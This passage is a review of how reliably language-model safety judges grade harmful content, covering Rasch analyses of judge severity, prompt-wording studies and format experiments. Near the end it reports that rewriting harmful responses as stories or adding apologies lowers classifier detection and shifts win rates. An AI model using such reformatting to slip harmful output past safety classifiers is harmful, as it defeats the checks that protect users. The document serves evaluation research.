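Infit and outfit should both be near 1. Higher values mean that a judge is more erratic than the model predicts, and lower values mean that its verdicts are too predictable. Outfit is very sensitive to unlikely verdicts. If a judge flags a response that it had a 5% chance of flagging, z² is 19, compared with 1 for any verdict at even odds. The same unlikely verdict adds only 0.90 to the numerator of infit, compared with 0.25 for the even-odds verdict. Infit is therefore more stable when most responses are clearly safe. The Council of Europe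 guide cites 0.5 to 1.5 as a common acceptable range and 0.7 to 1.3 as a narrower one.

A judge that is consistently far too strict can still fit the model well, so good fit does not mean a judge is accurate. The model's predictions depend on the whole panel, so a judge that correctly avoids an error the others share could fit badly.

A scale with three or more categories also allows a check on the order of the thresholds. Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 2 and a response has x = 0. If τ₁ is −1 and τ₂ is 1, the three categories have probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the thresholds are reversed, the probabilities are 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42, and the middle category is not the most probable at any level of harmfulness. The judge is then using the three-point scale almost as a yes-or-no question, and merging two categories would lose little information. Reversed thresholds don't mean that the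 judge has confused the order of the categories.

### Judges that discriminate unequally

The Rasch model lets judges differ in severity but assumes they are all equally able to tell harmful content from safe content. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, call this assumption unrealistic for many rating tasks, and it looks doubtful for harmfulness judges. In the data from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI Moderation discriminated far less well than the HarmBench classifier. In a Rasch model, this weaker discrimination can only appear as poor fit.

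Generalized models multiply the difference between the content's harmfulness and the judge's bar for flagging it by a slope that can vary between judges. Suppose two judges both have bars at zero, but the first has a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 0.5. If the content's harmfulness is 1 logit, the first judge flags it with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.62. At −1 logit, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.38. The second judge is more lenient with harmful content and stricter with safe content, so a single figure comparing their strictness would mislead.

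Mignemi and colleagues make the slope depend on both the rater and the question. They also let a rater's severity vary from one subject to another, and use the size of that variation to measure the rater's consistency. Two judges with the same average severity can then differ in how much their severity varies between responses.

A model that lets slopes differ between judges loses invariance, because harmfulness no longer cancels out when two judges are compared. The Council of Europe guide therefore excludes models with varying slopes from the Rasch family, and Sachdeva and Boudol argue that poor fit should prompt changes to the questions or the raters, not to the model. That is good advice for someone designing a new grading rubric, but someone auditing a fixed set of existing judges can't redesign them and has more to gain from a model that describes their unequal discrimination.

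Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, chose an alternative with slopes, the graded response model. It predicts the probability of reaching at least a given category instead of comparing neighbouring ones:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^[−a_g(θ − b_gk)])

The graded response model gives each version g of the grading prompt its own slope a_g and cutoffs b_gk, while the quality θ of a sample stays the same across versions. The partial credit model, a relative of the Rasch model, was rejected because it assumes equal slopes. However, the graded response model forces the cutoffs into ascending order, so it cannot reveal disordered thresholds as a Rasch analysis can.

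They had seven judges rate the quality of text and images, not harm, and altered the grading prompts with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. Their consistency measure compares how widely θ varies among samples with the same rating under each version of the prompt. Lower values mean greater consistency, and they accept values up to 0.10. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.04 when rating the relevance of summaries and 0.92 when rating their factual consistency. None of the seven judges was acceptable on every criterion, so a judge that is consistent across prompt versions on one criterion may not be on another.

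Rasch and graded response models both assume local independence, meaning that once the model has accounted for harmfulness and the bars, one verdict carries no information about another. Judges built on the same base model could easily break this assumption by making the same mistakes. A single judge that answers several questions in one reply could also break it if its first answer influences the rest. The analysis then treats repeated information as new, and its margins of error are too small.

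### Nine language models on a human hate-speech scale

The most detailed Rasch study of language models rating harmful text is by Sachdeva and Boudol. They used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which holds 50,070 social media comments and ratings from 11,143 people. Each rater answered ten questions about a comment, ranging from whether its sentiment was negative to whether it called for genocide. The corpus suits a Rasch study because its creators had already used Rasch methods to build its scale. The study provides evidence about judge strictness and question wording, but not about response format, because people wrote the comments and nobody rewrote them in different formats.

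For the main comparison, Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of 70 heavily rated comments and the difficulty of the ten questions at the values estimated from human ratings, then placed nine language models on the same scale. All nine had lower bars than the median human rater, meaning they were stricter and more readily chose the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. GPT-5.4 was closest to the human median, at −0.18 logits. Claude Opus 4.6 was at −0.49, GPT-OSS 120B was at −0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B was the strictest. For the same comment and question, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful answer are about 1.8 times those of GPT-5.4.

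Sachdeva and Boudol next extended the comparison to 33 models, one of which they reached through two different services, giving 34 raters. A model's bar correlated at 0.52 with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. More capable models thus tended to be more lenient, and among the nine main models, more lenient generally meant closer to the human median. The correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, and models from the same provider could differ widely. The 34 raters are also not fully independent, since eight are versions of Claude and seven are OpenAI models. The researchers suggest that better judgment, changes in training over time or the spread of reasoning models could explain the correlation, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

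A single severity estimate per model hides large differences between questions. When a term was added for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. Every model was stricter than its own average on the direct question of whether a comment was hate speech. On dehumanization, violence and genocide, the models were generally more lenient than their averages. For one comment describing violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models agreed that it was violent, but 75% of the humans also called it genocidal, compared with one of the nine models (11%). The models seem to apply the extreme labels literally and the general label broadly. If harmfulness judges behave similarly, a judge could be strict when asked "is this harmful?" and lenient when asked about a specific serious harm.

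Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. The thresholds between answer options were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack, but the five answer options for dehumanization, violence and genocide showed no consistent order. On the smaller set of 70 comments, the models agreed well about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. High agreement among judges therefore does not show that they use the whole answer scale.

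Agreement among models does not show that they agree with people. On the direct hate-speech question, the models' alpha was 0.861, well above the 0.662 among humans. Yet individual models agreed with the median human answer less on this question than on any of the other nine. A panel of such models would look very reliable even though it was stricter than people.

#### Question order and the group under attack

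To test the grading prompt, they reversed the order of the questions so that genocide came first. Most models became more lenient, though the change was significant only for the four least capable: Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Grok 4.1 and MiniMax M2.5. The odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B and 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5. The result isn't a pure order effect, because the reversed prompt also dropped an example from the question about dehumanization and left the last two questions in place. These details probably matter little across ten questions.

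Most bars stayed roughly the same when each question was asked in a separate call. The exception was MiniMax M2.5, which became much stricter. Its bar moved from −0.40 to −1.03, a larger shift than any model showed when the questions were reversed.

Finally, they added a term for each combination of model and target group, which works like a judge-by-format term. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant. All nine models were stricter toward comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most were stricter toward comments about Jewish people. The models were generally more lenient toward comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to be lenient and the less capable ones strict. With thousands of comments, even small effects can reach significance, so the count of 82 is better evidence that these interactions are common than that they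 are large. Strictness is also measured relative to the human scale, so if human raters underestimated the hatefulness of comments about Muslims, models that rated them correctly would appear too strict.

### Human ratings in the DICES data

Human raters of AI output also differ in strictness, which matters because their labels usually serve as the standard for automated judges. In the DICES dataset, a diverse group of raters judged the safety of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* (Niu, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) analysed a random subset of five raters and 100 conversations. The raters answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six questions, which covered harmful content, bias, misinformation, political affiliation, policy violations and overall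 safety.

The raters' severity spanned 2.49 logits, which means the strictest rater's odds of giving the more harmful of two neighbouring answers were 12 times those of the most lenient. The conversations' harmfulness spanned only 1.71 logits. All five raters had infit values between 0.89 and 1.16, so each applied a stable standard, but pairs of raters gave the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Niu and colleagues point out that such differences may be legitimate disagreement about what counts as harm. The Rasch model can show that a rater is consistently strict, but not whether the rater is wrong.

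"Unsure" was not the most probable answer at any level of harm, so the three-point scale worked almost as a yes-or-no question. Of the six questions, raters said yes most readily to overall harm and least readily to misinformation. These two questions were 2.41 logits apart, almost as far apart as the strictest and most lenient raters.

Other parts of the analysis are weaker. Niu and colleagues conclude that the six questions measure several distinct things, partly because the residual correlations between questions averaged −0.14. With six questions, an average of around −0.2 is normal even when a single dimension explains everything. The largest pattern in the residuals accounted for 27% of their variance, equivalent to about 1.6 questions, which is below the paper's own limit of 2 for a second dimension. Their factor analysis does support several dimensions, since a single factor fitted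 the answers badly. The article also contains a stray passage about a nine-point scale that DICES does not use. Finally, five raters are too few to show how much human raters in general differ.

A larger Rasch-type analysis of DICES, covering 104 raters and all 350 conversations, used logistic regression with random effects for each rater's threshold for calling a conversation unsafe and for each conversation's harmfulness. It also included terms for the rater's race and gender and for the topic. Asian raters judged 39.1% of conversations unsafe, and white raters 28.7%. The regression estimated the gap at 1.05 in log-odds (p = 0.025), but this estimate is uncertain because there were only 21 Asian and 25 white raters.

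The gap may also depend on the topic. It appeared to shrink by 0.68 logits for conversations about health, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.076). Only one of the reported race-by-topic effects passed the usual 0.05 threshold, and the model included several. There is thus moderate evidence that raters' backgrounds affect their overall strictness, but only weak evidence that the effect varies by topic. Whether or not it varies, an anchored scale depends on which people provided the anchor.

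### An audit of essay graders

Language models that grade essays also differ widely in severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then had 12 language models each score 977 Portuguese essays three times. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the judges ranged from 30 points more generous than human scores (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points harsher (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet the correlations between judges and human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56, so a researcher choosing a judge by correlation would not have seen these differences in severity.

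The human scores came from websites for practice essays, with no record of who gave them, so the zero point is uncertain, but the 219-point spread doesn't depend on it. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each with two trained human raters. The two humans differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the most generous and harshest judges were 15% to 33% apart. Some of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of people. Standard deviations allow for this, and by that measure the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the humans.

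All five version changes in the audit shifted the judge's severity by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. The smallest shift was 19 points, between two versions of Claude Opus. These shifts may not carry over to verdicts on harm, but they show that benchmark developers should not assume a judge will stay equally strict after an upgrade, even within one model family.

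The audit also applied generalizability theory to the same scores. Judge severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance, a standard deviation of about 64 points. That figure helps in planning how many judges to average, but the Rasch estimates are needed to see that Llama 3.3 70B was the only generous judge. Disagreement between judges about particular essays accounted for another 14.3% of the variance. The additive Rasch model has no term for this disagreement, so it appears only as poor fit.

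Fit was a problem. Infit values ran from 0.11 to 0.78, often far below 1, because judges scored five aspects of an essay in one reply and gave them similar marks. Sunkavalli therefore treated the Rasch model as a description and confirmed the ranking of judges with simple averages. In a follow-up test, scoring each aspect in a separate call cut the median leftover correlation between aspects from 0.31 to 0.16. Harmfulness grading could have the same problem when a judge gives several scores at once.

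Severity also depended on essay quality. On two of the four English sets, all 11 judges became harsher relative to humans as essays improved. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Sunkavalli guarded against a statistical artefact by sorting essays with one human's scores and measuring the judges against the other's. For the first two sets, shifting a judge's scores by a fixed amount would correct the average but leave errors at both ends of the scale.

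## Factorial studies of judge choice and grading-prompt wording

Two factorial (crossed) studies of harmfulness grading that appeared in April 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, the wording of the grading prompt accounts for less than half a percent of the variance. In the other, rewording the prompt moves one model's harmful rate by up to 20 percentage points. Part of the conflict arises because these figures measure different quantities, and copyright requests explain most of the rest.

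### Three judges and five grading prompts

Messing took 141 items from AILuminate, covering 12 hazard categories. Each item pairs a request with a model's response. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every item safe or unsafe, eight times for every combination of five grading prompts and three temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Of the about 50,000 verdicts, 94% were "safe".

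The judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score, and the wording of the grading prompt for under 0.5%. This variance measures how much the overall safe rate would change with a different judge, grading prompt and sample of items. Messing gives the shares for a single verdict in an appendix, and they are very different.

| Source | Share of variance in the benchmark average | Share of variance in one verdict |
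|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | Left out of the calculation |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% | 44.2% |
| Prompt-by-judge | 12.4% | At most 1.2% |
| Grading prompt | Under 0.5% | At most 1.2% |

The figures of 43.8% and 44.2% are similar but belong to different sources. Averaging over 141 items shrinks only the components that involve items, so a source that has little effect on a single verdict can dominate the average.

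The shares can also be converted roughly into percentage points using the two columns, which imply that the three judges' average safe rates have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Changing the wording moves one judge relative to the others by about 1 point, and all the judges together by at most about 0.2 points.

The large item-by-judge component means that judges disagree about which responses are unsafe, even when their overall rates are similar. To test whether this is because weaker judges make more mistakes, Messing had nine judges, in three groups of three, grade the same 24 items. The item-by-judge share was 60.6% among three leading closed models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 23.8% among the original three. These shares are imprecise with only 24 items, but they provide no evidence that better models agree more.

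Relying on one judge and one grading prompt also makes results look too precise. A standard error calculated only from the spread across items is 43% too small for the safety verdicts, according to Messing's appendix, though the abstract gives a range of 53% to 70% for safety and political ideology. Intervals that should have contained the full study's average 95% of the time did so 80% of the time.

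Messing projects that using three judges and three grading prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Nine fully independent measurements would cut it by 67%. The projected cut is smaller because using three judges divides the variance from judge strictness by only three. A 49% cut leaves 26% of the original variance. About 22 of those 26 percentage points would come from the three judge-related components in the table, so most of the remaining uncertainty would be due to which three judges the researcher chose.

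### Twelve grading prompts for one judge

For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grading prompts for a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Six prompts have the judge check a response claim by claim, and six have it give one overall assessment. Half of each group also describe the judge as an expert. This gives four types of prompt, each with three wordings. All 12 define a harmful response as one that contains specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in question. The judge graded six target models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench.

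The harmful rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, a range of 24.2 points. Changing only the wording within one type of prompt shifted the rate by up to 20.1 points. Over the six target models, the range averaged 13.4 points across all prompts and 10.8 points within a type. The deliberate differences between types had less effect. The harmful rate was 13.6% with overall-assessment prompts and 10.7% with claim-by-claim prompts, and it was 11.4% with the expert role and 12.9% without it.

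Most of the variation comes from the third set of wordings. Averaged over the target models, Zhang's harmful rates are 11.0% for the first wording of each type, 8.4% for the second and 17.0% for the third. Zhang suggests that the third set's description of the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist" may have made it stricter. But the third wording was also the strictest among prompts that don't describe the judge. One of these opens with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric", which doesn't sound severe. The cause may lie in the rest of the prompt, which Zhang's appendix summarizes but doesn't print.

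DeepSeek V3 ranked as the least safe model under every grading prompt, but the order of the middle models was less stable. In 84% of random resamples of the requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two grading prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own responses in that comparison.

Zhang also ran an experiment with three judges, but gave them different prompts. GLM-5 had the highest harmful rate, at 14.2%, which Zhang reports as a systematic difference between the judges. However, GLM-5 had received all the third wordings. The single-judge experiment shows how Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to the same prompts:

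| Grading prompts | Judge in the three-judge experiment | Its harmful rate | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, first and second wordings | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| Overall assessment, first and second wordings | MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
| All third wordings | GLM-5 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

When the prompts are matched, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2 are each about 3 points more lenient than Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5 looked strict because of its prompts. In these data, prompt wording made more difference than the choice of judge, the reverse of what Messing found.

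The grading prompt's wording mattered mostly for copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 400 requests. Across all target models, the share of copyright responses judged harmful varied by 39.6 points depending on the wording. The next largest difference was 5.4 points, for misinformation, and the judge never flagged a response about harassment. Zhang's category results imply that the share for the other 300 requests together varied by at most 3.5 points.

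Zhang attributes the copyright result to responses whose harmfulness is debatable, such as paraphrases of protected text. The definition of harm may also contribute. A page copied from a novel is not obviously "actionable information", so the judge has to interpret the definition, and small cues in the wording could affect that interpretation.

The published tables are not fully consistent. The category averages imply an overall harmful rate of 9.4%, but the results by prompt average 12.2%. This discrepancy doesn't undermine the finding that the harmful rate for copyright varied widely across prompts, because the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% and the other categories changed too little to produce that range.

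### Rewriting the policy with and without changing its meaning

Unlike the previous two studies, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) had people check that the reworded prompts meant the same thing. Its judges read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. The researchers rewrote only the policy. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure, some replaced words with equally forceful synonyms, and some moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators all had to agree that a rewrite preserved six aspects of the policy's meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerates.

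Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same. Weng and colleagues therefore ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate of disagreement between runs from the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite. The difference, the excess flip rate, is the share of verdicts that change because of the rewrite. The researchers also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

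| Judge | Flips when rerun | Excess flips: sentence structure | Excess flips: synonyms | Excess flips: exceptions moved | All flips: strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
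| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The paper's headline figure is a 9.1% flip rate for DeepSeek V3.2 when the exceptions were moved, although Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% when the sentence structure changed. Gemini's excess flip rate averaged 7.6% across the three kinds of equivalent rewrite, or 26.6% if its many unreadable verdicts all count as flips. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale judge in the study, showed no excess flips.

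In Weng and colleagues' data, the lenient policy changed at least four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did for every judge, even after subtracting the rerun rate. Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, all but one went from unsafe to safe. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic policy changes with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. The judges evidently follow the policy, though most also make some errors that depend on its wording.

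For the four main judges, 18% to 43% of flips were "unreasonable", meaning that they occurred on clear-cut records under equivalent rewrites. Random flips would give a similar figure, about 30%, because half of the records in this analysis were clear-cut and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent. GPT-5.6-sol's figure was 31% even though it had no excess flips, which suggests that its unreasonable flips are ordinary variation between runs.

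Weng and colleagues treat the range as an upper bound because moving an exception may change which rule seems most important. Without the rewrites that move an exception, the range is 15% to 34%. The excess flip rate on clear-cut records is better evidence because it accounts for variation between runs. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.7% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, all statistically significant.

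These rates depend on the policy as well as the judge. With a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the least affected of the four main judges to the most affected, so a judge that is robust to rewording in one test may not be robust in another. The judges also tended to flip on different records, with less than 20% overlap between any two of them.

### Why the prompt-wording results differ

In the April studies, Messing used three judges and Zhang's main experiment used only one, so Zhang's result combines a wording's effect on all judges with its effect on that particular judge. By the rough conversion above, these two effects together had a standard deviation of a little over 1 point in Messing's study. Twelve prompts drawn from a normal distribution with that standard deviation would typically span just under 4 points. Zhang's prompts spanned 12 points when averaged over the target models,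 so combining the two effects explains only part of the gap between the studies.

Copyright explains most of the remaining difference. When copyright requests are excluded, Zhang's prompts differ by at most 3.5 points, about what Messing's components predict. A quarter of HarmBench's requests concern copyright, whereas Messing's items are spread over 12 hazard categories, so a single contested category would affect Messing's average much less. The close match is partly luck, since the conversion starts from rounded percentages and three judges give only a rough estimate of any judge-related component.

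The choice of statistic exaggerates the contrast. A swing is the difference between the highest and lowest results, so it tends to grow as researchers add prompts, and Zhang tested 12 prompts to Messing's five. Reporting a share of variance instead would make even Zhang's result look negligible. Across Zhang's 12 prompts, the average harmful rate has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, but this accounts for only 1.7% of the variance in a single verdict.

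The wordings may also have differed more in meaning in Zhang's study than in Messing's. Zhang wrote each version independently, while Messing had a language model paraphrase one original instruction. This method tends to produce similar sentences, so Messing treats the estimated prompt effect as a lower bound. If the third wordings had simply told the judge to be stricter, the other categories should have moved more than they did, but the wordings may still differ in a way that matters mainly for copyright. Strict checks on meaning don't remove the problem either, because Weng and colleagues found excess flips under rewrites that all three annotators had approved.

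Wording has little effect when most of a benchmark's cases are obvious. In Zhang's study, the two models with the lowest harmful rates, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2, had swings of only 2.1 and 4.2 points. Wording probably had little effect on Messing's items for the same reason, since 94% of verdicts were "safe".

However, disagreement between human labels is a poor predictor of which cases are vulnerable. Weng and colleagues deliberately drew half of their ASSEBench sample from ambiguous records, which have different labels under strict and lenient standards, although only about 10% of the full benchmark is ambiguous. This barely inflated the excess flip rate, which was 3.6% overall and 3.3% on clear-cut records for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 3.6% and 3.7% for DeepSeek V3.2.

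A high flip rate can leave a benchmark average almost unchanged because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Messing's model also has no term for a wording that affects one judge's verdicts on particular items, so it counts the resulting flips as random variation. In the policy study, the judges' flips overlapped little, which suggests that such effects are common.

For most kinds of harm, careful rewording probably changes a benchmark's harmful rate by a few percentage points at most. But outside copyright, Zhang's average harmful rate was only about 7%, so a change of 3.5 points would be half that rate. In a contested category, wording can matter more than any other part of the design. No other judge graded the responses under all 12 prompts, so we don't know whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 is unusually sensitive to wording.

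### Reliability across benchmarks and scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used generalizability theory to test whether a single safety score can rank models reliably. Six models took four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored responses.

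The generalizability coefficient for a score combining the four benchmarks was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.000 to 0.879. A coefficient of 0.251 would make the combined score nearly useless for ranking models, but six models and four benchmarks are too few for a precise estimate, and the true reliability could be anything from zero to very good. Gringras concludes only that such a score should not decide whether to deploy a model.

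The study has another example of a factor that explains little of the variance but can have a large effect. The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Yet one scaffold, which splits a task between several model calls and combines their answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average. That average includes opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy benchmark, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points.

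Gringras did not cross several judges or grading prompts, so the coefficient does not account for variation in either. In the same study, replacing the language-model judge with a keyword-based refusal detector would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a separate experiment, removing the answer options from multiple-choice questions raised scores on all three safety benchmarks tested, with increases of 4.8 points for social bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. However, a program scored the multiple-choice answers by extracting the chosen option, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of response format from that of scoring method.

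### Response format hidden inside the item

None of these four studies had judges grade the same content in several response formats. For Messing, an item is a request together with one fixed response, so each item combines content and format. If one judge is lenient toward stories, the analysis records a disagreement about the items that are stories. The item-by-judge component, at 44% of the variance in one verdict, could therefore contain a large format effect or none. If all the judges were lenient toward stories, that leniency would look like a real difference in harmfulness between items.

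Weng and colleagues used records of agent behaviour that have the same limitation, since each appears in only one form. Gringras's scaffolds change the responses, but they can change content and form together.

Format might explain one pattern in Zhang's results. For five of the six target models, the overall-assessment prompts led to more flagged responses than the claim-by-claim prompts did. For MiniMax M2, the claim-by-claim prompts led to more, with 2.8% of responses flagged compared with 0.4%. Perhaps MiniMax M2 writes cautious answers that contain an isolated risky statement, which a judge notices only when checking each claim. Or its answers may contain different information from the other models' answers. With only one response from each model to each request, the data are consistent with both explanations.

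## Experiments that change only the form of a response

Experiments published since March 2025 have given judges the same content in different forms. Some rewrote each response in another style. This approximates the variety that target models produce on their own, but it can change the content. Others added a sentence or two to the original response, which leaves its content intact but reveals less about formats such as lists and stories.

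### Lists, news prose and stories

Eiras and colleagues took their 100 responses from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark in which three annotators had labeled each response as harmful or not by majority vote. They instructed a small language model, Mistral Nemo, to rewrite each response as a bullet-point list, as formal news prose and as a story, changing only the style and keeping the same keywords and information. Human labels for the rewrites matched the original labels for every list and story, and for 99% of the news versions.

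Four trained classifiers from 2024 graded the original and rewritten responses. Each cell below shows the false negative rate, then the false positive rate.

| Judge | Original | Bullet list | News prose | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.04 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.18 |
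| WildGuard | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

With 50 harmful and 50 safe responses, a single verdict moves a rate by 0.02. Turning responses into lists changed no judge's misses by more than one, and it removed three of the HarmBench classifier's false alarms. News prose doubled that classifier's misses, from 6 to 12, but had little effect on the other judges. With stories, the false negative rate rose by 0.24 for the HarmBench classifier, 0.20 for ShieldGemma and 0.10 for WildGuard. (The paper's text gives 0.12 for WildGuard, which doesn't match its table.)

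These three classifiers also flagged fewer of the safe stories, so they became more lenient overall. The change was clearest in ShieldGemma, whose discriminability (d′) barely moved, from 1.28 to 1.23, while its criterion (c) rose from 0.64 to 1.14. It separated harmful from safe stories about as well as before but needed more evidence to flag either. The HarmBench classifier became both more lenient and less accurate, with d′ falling from 1.9 to 1.4.

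Shifts of this size could change a published score substantially. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the original responses and 39 of the stories. If a target model gave all its answers as stories, its attack success rate under this classifier would be 16 percentage points lower for the same content. The rate would be 13 points lower under ShieldGemma and 8 points lower under WildGuard, but 4 points higher under Llama Guard 3.

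The judges ran at temperature 0, so random variation between runs should not explain these changes, but a different sample of 100 responses might give different results. McNemar's exact test uses only the verdicts that changed to test whether more of them went one way than chance would explain. The paper reports totals rather than individual changes, so the p-values here are a best case that assumes no verdict moved against the trend. In that case, p is below 0.001 for the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma on stories, 0.008 for WildGuard on stories and 0.016 for the HarmBench classifier on news prose. Every other change has a p of at least 0.125, including all the list results and Llama Guard 3's apparent strictness toward stories. The table contains 12 comparisons, so the news result is weak evidence on its own.

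There is another reason to be cautious about the list results. Eiras and colleagues print only one rewritten response, and its original was already a numbered list. If many of the other originals were too, rewriting them as bullet points would have changed very little.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) reports a less controlled comparison that is consistent with the story results. A trained classifier labeled none of 150 responses to a fiction-based attack as harmful, while a prompted judge labeled 56 as harmful, though the two may use different definitions of success.

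### Longer rewordings, apologies and citations

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 as pairwise judges. They reworded each response at greater length, or added an opening apology, a made-up citation or a closing offer of help. Command R, one of the 11 judges, wrote the longer versions and was instructed not to add information.

The tie test compares a response with its altered copy, which isolates the effect of the alteration. A second test, closer to a real benchmark, uses 2,303 pairs of responses from different target models, alters all the responses from one model and measures how much that model's win rate changes. Both tests average the results over the two orders in which a judge can see a pair.

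Each cell in the table gives the tie test result followed by the shift in win rate, both in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the judge rated the altered version as safer.

| Judge | Longer rewording | Opening apology | Made-up citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8 / 0 | 66 / 6 | −19 / 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 / 0 | 48 / 12 | 2 / −1 |
| Command R Plus | 0 / 0 | −2 / 1 | −2 / −1 |
| Command R | 8 / −1 | −49 / −8 | −48 / −8 |
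| Mistral Large | −5 / −1 | 39 / 1 | −3 / −5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −22 / −2 | 40 / 5 | −9 / −5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −5 / 0 | 46 / 4 | −4 / 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −12 / −1 | 67 / 10 | −16 / −5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −25 / −1 | 97 / 15 | −10 / −3 |
| GPT-4o | −14 / −1 | 83 / 13 | −4 / −7 |
| GPT-4o mini | −9 / −1 | 76 / 12 | −7 / −5 |

Most judges ignored the extra length or mildly penalized it. Seven of the 11 preferred the shorter copy in the tie test, and the average across all judges was −7 points. In the more realistic test, no win rate moved by more than 2 points. Rerunning a judge on unchanged pairs moved win rates by up to 0.6 points, so some of the length shifts are barely larger than noise.

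Apologies had by far the largest effect in the tie test, where nine judges strongly preferred the apologetic copy. Command R had the opposite preference, and Command R Plus almost always recognized a tie. The average shift was only 6.5 points in the win-rate test, compared with 46 in the tie test, probably because responses from two different models usually differ in content as well, so an apology can decide only the close cases. Apologies still moved win rates by at least 10 points for five judges, enough to reverse the order of two similar target models. Panels of judges reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

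In four of the five model families, an apology shifted the win rate more when the smaller model was the judge than when the larger one was. The GPT-4 family was the exception. In the tie test, the effect of an apology had no consistent relationship with model size.

Ten judges rated responses with a made-up citation as less safe than the originals, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not establish why. They treat the citation as irrelevant to safety, but a false source can make misinformation more convincing, so a judge that marks the response down may be responding to a real harm. The closing offer of help did not consistently help or hurt the response. In the tie test, it counted against the response by 17 points with Claude 3 Sonnet and in its favor by 10 points with Claude 3 Haiku. It changed win rates by at most 2 points.

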